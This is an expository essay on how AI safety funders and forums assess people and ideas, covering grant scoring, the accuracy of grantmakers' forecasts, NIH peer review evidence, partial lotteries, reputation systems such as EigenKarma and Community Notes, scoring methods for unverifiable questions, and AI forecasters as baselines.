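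This order can lead to herding. Suppose the investigator gives +5, and two colleagues would each give +1 after reading only the application. The average would be 2.3, and the application would fail. If the investigator's enthusiasm raises each colleague's score to +2, the average is 3 and the application passes. The assessment also gives reasons that colleagues can check, which makes it more useful than a score alone. But they could write down their own scores before reading it and revise them afterwards.

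Funders make most of these judgements without doing any calculations. In the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a representative of the fund guessed that managers explicitly estimated the value of 5–20% of grants.

When the managers stepped down in August 2026, they closed the fund instead of handing over its name. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", so a new team would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned. The charity evaluator Giving What We Can applied the same principle. It had decided in 2023 to rely on the old fund, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* says this conclusion doesn't apply to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has new full-time managers. The successor plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why, and asks donors to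 judge it by those.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and regranting

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives several judges separate influence over the money. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes a plan for six "recommenders" on the main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, with $14–28 million to distribute in total. To be sure of consideration, an applicant first needs a "speculation grant", an early payment approved by one member of a separate group. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, but the share among all applicants may be lower, because applications without one rarely reach evaluation.

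Recommenders estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be for each project they assess. A recommender might think that the first $100,000 for project A is the best use of money, and that beyond that amount, projects A and B are equally good uses. Software turns these estimates into an order for spending the money.

In 2026, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong launched a newer platform that uses the same system, called the S-process. *Lightcone Commons* describes how funders there rank the evaluators they trust, much as evaluators rank projects. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one funder with $3 million and another with $1 million both want a project to get $80,000, they pay $60,000 and $20,000. If the smaller funder wants it to get $120,000, that funder pays the other $40,000 alone.

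A project that one judge loves and others dislike has a much better chance under this system. Scores of +5, −1 and −1 average 1, well below the ARM Fund's threshold, but on Lightcone Commons the enthusiast can back the project with whatever money funders have entrusted to them, and nobody can block it. This protects unusual ideas from a conformist majority, but it also makes harmful mistakes more likely. If six evaluators each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly backing a dangerous project, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them would back it.

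Funders on the platform still have to decide which evaluators to trust. Habryka recommends that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching the evaluators debate. That lets funders check the evaluators' reasoning, but it also favours evaluators who argue well. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, whether or not the projects succeed.

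Regranting gives individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement. At Manifund, regrantors decide independently, everything is public, and applicants can get an answer within days, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, worth about $6 million. In a similar scheme at Lightcone Commons, if a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next funding round also supports it, the first $10,000 from that round refills the grantor's budget. Funders are also encouraged to give more to grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly.

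This gives grantors a kind of track record, but it mainly measures how well they anticipate the evaluators' opinions. Like LessWrong's annual review, it replaces a first opinion with a later, better-informed one. A grantor who backed something valuable that the evaluators didn't appreciate would run out of money.

A critic on the EA Forum has complained that the major AI safety funders rely on informal, subjective judgement and lack written scoring rubrics, which could help correct for personal friendships. Coefficient Giving does describe its assessment as holistic. The ARM Fund's numerical scores are more formal, but they could still be based on vague impressions.

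### How well grantmakers forecast their own grants

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In the document recommending a grant, investigators could add predictions such as a 70% chance that an organisation would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the results across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded, from farm animals to AI.

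| Forecasts by March 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Came true | 382 |
| Didn't come true | 361 |
| Reviewed, but not marked true or false | 115 |
| Due, but not yet reviewed | 487 |
| Not yet due, or without an end date | 1,505 |
| Total | 2,850 |

The 743 Open Philanthropy staff forecasts marked true or false had a Brier score of 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Untrained volunteers in the first year of Tetlock's forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, though on different questions. In a quarter of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, the staff forecasts did no better than always saying 50%.

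The staff were mostly well calibrated. The clearest exception was predictions they made with more than 90% confidence, only slightly more than half of which came true. There were just eight of these, so they had little effect on the overall score. But if each had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer of the eight would do so less than 1% of the time.

Staff were weaker at telling the grants that would go well from those that wouldn't. Resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures this, was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38 between forecasts and outcomes, after correcting for miscalibration. Perfect calibration would have improved the Brier score only from 0.217 to 0.213. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become well calibrated just by learning the limits of their knowledge, whereas good resolution takes research.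 Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

Even this modest result may overstate the investigators' accuracy. They could choose which events to forecast, and they usually decided for themselves whether a forecast had come true. Nearly half of the forecasts that were due had no true-or-false verdict. Investigators wrote their forecasts in documents meant to win approval for a grant, which gave them a reason to sound confident.

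The bigger limitation is what the forecasts covered. Open Philanthropy logged predictions only for grants it approved, so they can't show whether it rejected the right people. Most of Prieto's examples are about milestones, such as hiring staff or starting a trial, and a project can meet all its milestones without making AI any safer. Others are about opinions, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, or a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the work "very good". An investigator can do well on such questions by knowing what colleagues admire.

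Coefficient Giving's grantmakers continue to make forecasts, but its page about them still cites the 2022 analysis for their accuracy. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, has since reviewed its own forecasts. Of 660 forecasts it made about grants between 2021 and 2023, 198 had results. GiveWell called its score reasonable but found it had a lot of work to do to make the exercise useful.

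### Whether expert reviewers can pick winners

Much better data exist for medical research. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of scientists score applications by a formal procedure, which is roughly what critics of AI safety funders want.

In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. When a funded application's review score was one standard deviation worse, the grant produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents, after controlling for the applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution. The reviewers' scores therefore added information beyond the applicant's reputation. The main weakness is that these measures don't show whether the research was correct.

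Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed part of the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016). They kept the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, because by then the NIH rarely funded anything lower. Within this group, scores predicted productivity poorly.

The two results are compatible, because leaving out low-scoring applications weakens the correlation, just as leaving out unpopular forum posts does. If reviewers' scores and later success both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, and the funder supported the top-scoring tenth, the correlation among funded projects would be only about 0.23. A study of funded grants can therefore make reviewers look much worse at predicting success than they are. But the weaker correlation is the relevant one when a panel with money for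 ten projects has to choose between the tenth and the eleventh.

Including rejected applicants would probably make the reviewers look better at choosing grants than they are, since not getting the money would itself reduce what those applicants achieved.

Reviewers also disagree with one another. For *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 applications under conditions like the NIH's. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications. All 25 projects had won NIH funding, some after resubmission, so the experiment shows that reviewers couldn't rank good proposals consistently, though they might still have agreed about bad ones.

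The same pattern probably holds for AI safety funders, which have less evidence to judge by. Their staff may be good at rejecting hopeless applications but poor at ranking the rest. Unlike the NIH, they can't count on publications and citations to reveal their mistakes within a few years.

### The case for a partial lottery

If reviewers can recognise good applications but can't rank them, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Fang and Casadevall have argued that the NIH should adopt one, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for small exploratory grants.

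A lottery would save reviewers' time and give well-known applicants no advantage once they had passed the first stage. Winners and losers would also be equally strong on average, so a funder that followed both groups could measure how much difference its money made, which none of the studies of NIH scores can do.

Li and Agha's results support the main reply, that even a weak ability to rank proposals is worth using. This ability matters most when a few grants produce most of the value, as AI safety funders generally expect. Suppose that 100 applications pass the first stage, the funder can afford 50, and two of the 100 will turn out to be extraordinary. A lottery would fund one of the two on average. If reviewers had a 60% chance of ranking each of them in the top half, the funder would support 1.2 on average, or 20% more. Whether that gain justifies the reviewers' time depends on what else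 they could have done with it.

A lottery is also designed for a shortage of money, and AI safety currently has a greater shortage of people to assess projects. Coefficient Giving set no maximum number of grants in its governance call and intended to fund every project above its bar, so a lottery among those projects would only have turned some of them away. A lottery makes more sense for a small fund with hundreds of respectable applications, as long as its reviewers can first remove any project that might do harm.

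### Whether forecasting research deserves funding

Funders could choose people, or advisers, by their forecasting records. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting counted experience as a forecaster in an applicant's favour, but didn't ask how accurate their forecasts were. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund, which was behind that request. *About the Fund* says that the fund closed on 30 March and that the most important forecasting grants continue through other funds.

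Effective altruists then argued about whether they should fund forecasting at all. The critic who started the debate had been the top-ranked trader on the prediction market site Manifold for about a year, so he stood to gain if people thought forecasting was useful. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, he estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on it. He compared this with hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and said he could find no similar list of decisions that forecasts had improved. He argued that funders who make risky bets in the hope of a few big successes have to stop when the successes don't come. He suspected that forecasting survives because it is fun and has become part of the community's culture.

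The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on "Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it"* that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is just as hard to measure. His best public example was the institute's 2022 tournament, where participants predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks. Coefficient Giving told the institute that this had helped inspire a call for better benchmarks.

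The benchmark prediction was right, and the example shows that a funder listened, but not that the funder would have done worse without the forecast. The confidential examples may be better, but only the institute's funders have seen them. Another participant argued that such influence could even be harmful, because the tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of human extinction from AI at less than 1%, which he considered ludicrously low. His objection depends on that estimate being too low, which is what the two sides disagree about.

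Other defenders thought forecasting was useful for finding talented people. They named successful forecasters who went on to do influential work on AI, including Peter Wildeford and Eli Lifland. Funders should want to know whether forecasting skill predicts who will do good work, but a few memorable successes don't establish that it does. Somebody would also have to count the good forecasters who achieved little and the influential researchers who never forecast anything.

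The institute's chief executive also conceded that he was "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters had predicted AI progress, and said the research would be much more helpful if it identified which experts to trust. If the institute can use its expert panel, LEAP, to find forecasters who stay accurate from year to year, funders will have a way to choose advisers that doesn't depend on reputation.

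Forecasts may not lead funders to make better decisions. A researcher involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, wrote in the same debate that she was confident that large organisations were interested in forecasts but that most would do nothing substantial with them. She knew of no randomised trials on the subject and was working on one.

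## Ways to tie reputation to accuracy, and the case against them

Forums and funders could also change what earns people a reputation. Several methods exist as prototypes or are already used in other communities, but nobody has tested whether any of them leads AI safety readers to trust people who are more accurate.

### Forecasting scores beside usernames

One LessWrong user suggested letting readers hover over a name to see that person's calibration or prediction market results. The site could also give accurate forecasters a badge or hold a yearly competition. The software would be fairly cheap, since forums could import scores from sites such as Metaculus and Manifold.

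The main drawback is the time it takes forecasters, because a useful score needs many questions. Suppose one person knows that the true probability of each event is 50%, while another's forecasts are always 10 percentage points off. Their Brier scores will differ by 0.01 on average. They would both have to answer about 400 of the same questions before that gap was twice its typical random error. If the second person were 20 points off, about 100 questions would be enough. By comparison, only 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved after three years.

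The people whose scores readers would most like to see may not enter forecasting competitions. An AI safety researcher who often writes on LessWrong said he would probably skip a competition because it would take too long. He thought the people he wants to persuade either already take his ideas seriously or wouldn't care about his forecasting record.

A prize for first place would also encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of five unrelated events is 80% likely. Saying 100% for all five gives a perfect score about a third of the time. Saying 80% for each gives a better score on average but never a perfect one, so it will rarely win against many forecasters who exaggerate. A forum would do better to show average scores, along with the number of questions behind them, than to name a winner.

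### Ranking posts by a market on the later review

LessWrong already has markets on whether popular posts will do well in its annual review, and it could use the prices to rank posts. If traders thought a dull-looking technical post had a 40% chance of making the top 50 and a popular joke had a 1% chance, the technical post would appear first. Readers would get a forecast of the community's later judgement within days instead of waiting more than a year.

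This would work only if people traded on most posts, but at present many prices never move from the opening 14%. A thin market is also easy to manipulate, especially with play money. An author's friends could push up the price of a post to get it onto the front page, and the extra readers might then vote for it in the review, which would earn the friends a profit.

More seriously, traders would be predicting votes, which a post can win without being right. A forum could instead pay specialists to check the factual claims in a random sample of posts, settle the markets on those posts by the results, and refund all other bets. Traders wouldn't know in advance which posts the specialists would check, so they would have a reason to consider the accuracy of every post. But if specialists checked 20 posts out of 360, only one bet in 18 would count, and the prizes would have to be large enough to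 make up for that. The design also wouldn't work for much of the writing about future AI, because specialists couldn't check its claims.

### EigenKarma

Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development built a prototype of EigenKarma, which replaces the single karma score with a different score for each reader. When a reader upvotes someone, the system counts the upvote as a small sign of trust and passes some of that trust to the people that person has upvoted, and so on through the network.

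Suppose trust halves at each step. A reader gives all their upvotes to Ann, who has divided hers equally between Ben and Cat. If Ann's opinion has a weight of 1, Ben's and Cat's each have 0.25. A thousand fake accounts that upvote one another have a weight of zero, because nobody the reader trusts has ever upvoted them. On LessWrong today, those accounts could each add a point to a post's score until a moderator noticed.

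The developers thought funders could use the system too. A grantmaker who knows little about a subject could start from a few researchers they trust and see which applicants those researchers rate highly. This would be quicker than asking for references, but the grantmaker would still be relying on reputation.

The prototype weakened privacy, because somebody could open a new account, upvote one person and see roughly whom that person trusts. Newcomers would also have trouble being noticed, since nobody trusts them yet. A critic worried about groupthink and polarisation. A supporter replied that people form tribes anyway and that hostile groups may be better off apart.

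EigenKarma would stop a majority from burying a minority's posts, because each side would have its own ranking. But readers who trust only people they agree with would see even less criticism than they do now. The system would also spread misplaced trust. A forum could test a version that starts from users with good forecasting records instead of each reader's favourites.

### Agreement across opposed groups

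Some rating systems reward support from people who usually disagree. The best known is Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add corrections to misleading posts. Users write the notes and rate one another's. Software uses past ratings to place each rater and note on a scale that reflects the main division among users. It then estimates how helpful a note is after allowing for people's tendency to favour their own side.

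On an alignment forum, the division might be between people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't. Suppose 160 worried readers and 40 sceptics rate two comments.

| Comment | Worried readers who like it | Sceptics who like it | Total likes | Estimate for a reader halfway between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 148 | 50% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 140 | 70% |

Comment A wins on total votes because the worried camp is larger. Comment B wins once the system allows for that.

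This method would suit short factual corrections, which people on both sides can accept without changing their minds about AI, but it would work badly for the central disputes. If one camp is right about how dangerous AI is, its best arguments may get little support from the other camp, and a vague compromise would rank above them. The method also needs plenty of ratings from both sides. If only five sceptics rate a comment, one of them can change that camp's figure by 20 percentage points. On a forum where nearly everybody agrees about AI, the software might pick up some other division, such as whether people like the moderators.

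### Scored predictions in grant applications

Funders could ask every applicant to put probabilities on the same 20 questions about the next year of AI research. They could also ask for a few predictions about the applicant's own project, such as a 60% chance that a method will still work on a larger model. Answering would take an hour or two. Someone at the fund would later have to judge what came true, and that step is easy to neglect, as the gaps in Open Philanthropy's records show.

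Grant applicants have a reason to sound confident about their projects. A funder can reduce this problem by ignoring their predictions when it makes the original grant and looking at them only when the grantee applies for renewal. Applicants who know that the funder will check may also choose milestones they are almost certain to meet, a problem that shared questions avoid.

Twenty questions can reveal gross overconfidence, though they are far too few to rank applicants. If somebody gives a 95% chance to each of 20 unrelated events and only 12 happen, bad luck is not a believable explanation. But events in AI are often related, so one surprising model could make a sensible applicant wrong on half the questions.

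### Scoring answers that nobody can check

None of this helps with questions that will not resolve for decades, if ever, so economists and psychologists have looked for ways to score a forecast by comparing it with other people's answers.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which the organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and get near the truth, their best way to match it is to do the same.

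Forecasters may also care about being right for its own sake. In the paper's model, a person who gives weight *a* to the truth and weight *b* to the prize does best by submitting:

forecast = (*a* × own estimate + *b* × what she expects the others to say) / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a researcher privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth.

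| What she expects the other team to say | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% |

The forecaster answers honestly only if she expects the others to agree with her. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think that choosing forecasters with strong records reduces it, because she would then have less reason to think the others are biased. They also consider a forecaster who has found an obscure but important article. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, so she should use it. But everyone on the other team could read the article and still find it unconvincing, which is closer to what happens in arguments about AI risk.

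Laziness is another danger. If everyone expects the others to submit the first number from a web search, they can all submit it and collect the prize. The paper's remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious, and to have outside judges assess the written reasoning.

The researchers also tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and Covid cases. They told one group it would be scored against the outcomes, another that it would be scored against a panel of superforecasters, and a third that it would not be scored. Typical accuracy scores were almost the same in the first two groups (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better) and worse in the third (−0.34). On a measure that also covered people's uncertainty, the group scored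 against outcomes did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

This is encouraging, but nobody had much reason to think that superforecasters were biased about the oil price. On AI risk, the choice of panel could determine the result. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1%, so a panel like that would reward low answers, while a panel of alignment researchers would probably reward much higher ones.

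#### The Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, Prelec (2004) tried to remove the advantage of agreeing with the majority. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores high if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose researchers vote on whether a particular safety method will still work on superhuman AI. On average they predict that 20% will say no, but 30% do. Ignoring a technical detail about how the predictions are averaged, each person who said no scores the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or +0.41, and each person who said yes scores the natural logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or −0.13. The minority therefore scores higher than the majority.

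In theory, respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly, even if they expect to be in the minority. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone with an unusual view will usually expect it to be more common than other people predict. Respondents also earn points for predicting the votes accurately, which rewards knowing the consensus but doesn't require them to misreport their own view.

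However, the truth serum rewards sincere answers, which can still be wrong. A later method treats the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted, as correct. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know that it isn't expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than predicted. The method works when the minority knows something that the majority doesn't, including that the majority will get it wrong.

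It is much less clear that AI risk is like this. Each camp knows the other's arguments, and neither thinks it is missing a simple fact. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated how worried other people were. In a truth serum survey, that mistake would make worry seem less common than predicted and lower its score, whether or not the worry was justified.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, accept that paying people to agree brings out only what everybody already knows. They propose asking people for forecasts in turn, showing each person all the earlier ones, and ending the process at random. With a 5% chance of stopping after each forecast, there would be about 20 forecasts on average. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the person making it has seen the most information. The last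 few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then a stable strategy, provided everyone starts from the same assumptions and has separate evidence. AI safety researchers often break both conditions, because they start from different assumptions and read the same essays. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that the few real tests of such methods have had mixed results. In a review of the field, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive methods may be easier to test and use, which favours reciprocal scoring. For now, these methods are more useful for getting people to think carefully about distant questions than for deciding who deserves a reputation.

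### What AI forecasters change

AI systems have recently made it easy to tell whether a person's forecasts are better than forecasts anyone could have looked up. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

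The institute acknowledges that the superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result, arguing that many of the market questions can be answered with only a sports database or climate records. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the complaint about outdated human scores is fair.

Metaculus's contest avoids that problem because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so the choice of bot matters.

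These AI forecasts are cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system read 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

#### A baseline for judging people

Whenever somebody makes a prediction, a forum or funder could get an AI forecast on the same question and later compare their scores. This would largely keep people from looking better just because they answered easier questions.

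| | Person's Brier score | AI's score on the same questions | Improvement on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Eli | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Dana has the better raw score, but a reader would have learned slightly more from the AI. Eli was wrong more often but had information that the AI didn't have. Checking 50 predictions this way would cost about $400 at Alexander's price. The check has to happen when the person makes the prediction, because a later model's training data may include the answer. This method therefore can't settle the arguments about what Yudkowsky or Hanson wrote in 2008.

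Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what such a record might look like, with probabilities from experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems side by side. The experts forecast only six events, again too few to rank anybody.

#### When the score belongs to the tool

AI forecasts also make raw scores less informative about people, because anyone can now copy a good forecast. ForecastBench has a similar problem with its market questions, which come with the market's recent price. A forecaster who repeats that price scores 70.9 out of 100. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of the 527 entrants tested did significantly worse than someone copying the price would. The evidence of doing better was reasonably good only for the superforecasters (75.6) and Cassi (76.6).

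ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when they were given the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely more than they would have got by always saying 50%. Someone who saw only the higher score might think the models were fairly good forecasters, when most of the skill came from the traders who set the price.

In the same way, a forum user who pastes in an AI system's answers could earn a score close to an expert's. Readers who only want an accurate number have no reason to object, but the score doesn't justify deferring to that user on anything else. A forum can't prevent copying, because nobody can tell whether a person looked at an AI forecast first. But it can give credit only for improvements on the AI's forecast, so that copying earns nothing.

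The baseline is weakest on AI progress, the subject that matters most for AI safety. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that both human and AI superforecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a law would affect the economy if it passed. A person who regularly beats the AI on AI progress is showing real knowledge, but the margin may overstate how much, because anyone who expected rapid progress would have beaten it.

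People may also ignore the baseline when they dislike it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, checked by monitoring data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting a lot of money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, though he admitted that this looked bad.

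### The case against rewarding accuracy

#### Arguments may be worth more than predictions

LessWrong's Oliver Habryka reportedly thinks adding considerations to a debate is usually much more valuable than making predictions. The researcher who would skip a competition gave the example of Einstein, whose theory predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. If Einstein had announced the number without the theory, nobody would have learned much from it, and probably nobody would have organised an expedition to check it.

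This is a good reason not to replace karma with forecasting scores. It is a weaker reason not to show both, because readers don't use a writer's reputation only to choose what to read, where originality matters most. They also use it to decide what to believe when they can't follow the argument, and then accuracy matters most. Einstein's prediction also helped people decide whether the theory was right.

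Arguments could be given their own scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose testing how well forecasters can predict their peers' judgements of which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking. That would be more systematic than karma, but it would still measure opinion. A simpler test is whether reading an argument improves people's forecasts on questions that later resolve. A forum could show the argument to a random half of a group of forecasters and compare the two halves' scores.

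#### Skill may not carry over to unprecedented AI

The same researcher doubted that someone in 1400 who was good at predicting wars and famines would have foreseen the industrial revolution. He expects advanced AI to be a similar break from the past. He also pointed out that skilled forecasters strongly disagree about it, so some of them must be wrong despite their records.

Even a good record of forecasting AI may not predict later accuracy. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people in AI safety earned their reputations by extending trends in AI capabilities, while the future of AI now depends increasingly on politics, economics and culture. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about society, predicting a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological blocs. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that China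 would combine its AI companies' work by mid-2026, but they are still competing.

The 2022 tournament supports some of this worry, since it found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about risk. But Nardo's examples show that a record can be informative if divided by subject. A reader could trust Kokotajlo more on what AI systems will be able to do than on how voters will react. Another LessWrong user made a similar point in reply to the researcher, arguing that who will hold power after AI arrives is partly a geopolitical question, so people with good records in geopolitics deserve a hearing on it.

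The objection also applies to every other source of status. If success at forecasting next year's AI doesn't carry over to superintelligence, there is no obvious reason why success at collecting upvotes or citations would, and a forecasting record is at least evidence of past accuracy.

#### Visible rankings may discourage beginners

People learn partly by trying out half-formed ideas, and they may stop doing so if each mistake lowers a number beside their name. LessWrong shows the karma of posts and comments but hides a user's total until the reader hovers over or clicks the name. The researcher approves because his own posts vary widely in quality and he wants people to judge each one by its content.

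Little direct evidence exists about forecasting scores. The Wikipedia experiments suggest that awards can encourage or discourage people, but a poor public score might be more discouraging than a missing award. A forum could make scores optional and hide them until a user had at least 100 resolved forecasts. That threshold would also filter out scores that are mostly luck.

Tying reputation to accuracy would help some beginners. A newcomer to LessWrong has weak votes and no reputation, and has to write something popular to change that. A good forecasting record would give them another way to be taken seriously, one that doesn't depend on people liking their conclusions.

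#### Communities need people to pursue unlikely ideas

In 1990, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that choices that are reasonable for each scientist can be bad for science as a whole. Suppose ten researchers each choose one of two approaches to a problem. Approach A has an 80% chance of being the right one and approach B has a 20% chance. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 50% chance of solving the problem.

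| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% |

If all ten researchers follow the evidence to the likelier approach, the group does worst. Kitcher suggested that a desire for credit can help. If the researchers on the successful approach share the credit equally, each of ten people on A can expect 8% of the credit. Someone who moves to B alone can expect 10%, so an ambitious researcher will move. A second researcher would do better to stay on A, so the group falls short of the best division but does better than before. A community that gave status only to people who backed the right approach, with no extra credit for being one of the few who did, would lose this benefit.

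Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, reached a related conclusion in 2007 using computer simulations. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, share their results and switch to whichever looks better. When everyone sees every result at once, a few unlucky trials can persuade the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections learn more slowly but get the right answer more often. Zollman later found that stubbornness can help in the same way, though groups that are both stubborn and poorly connected do badly. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have since shown that having fewer connections helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the methods are almost equally good and data is scarce. Alignment research may well be such a problem.

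These are strong arguments against giving all the grants and jobs to people with the most accurate beliefs, but they don't show that a community should believe its long-shot researchers' probabilities. Somebody can work on approach B while giving it a 20% chance of being right, and under a proper scoring rule they get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Scoring might even help unlikely projects if funders are willing to fund long shots, because an applicant who honestly gives an idea a 10% chance would no longer lose out to one who claims 60% for a similar idea.

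Zollman's result suggests a danger in showing the best forecasters' current views. If a forum puts high scores beside people's names, everyone may copy the same few leaders, and the forum will lose the independent opinions that could have exposed a shared mistake. It could avoid much of this by hiding all forecasts until everyone has submitted one.
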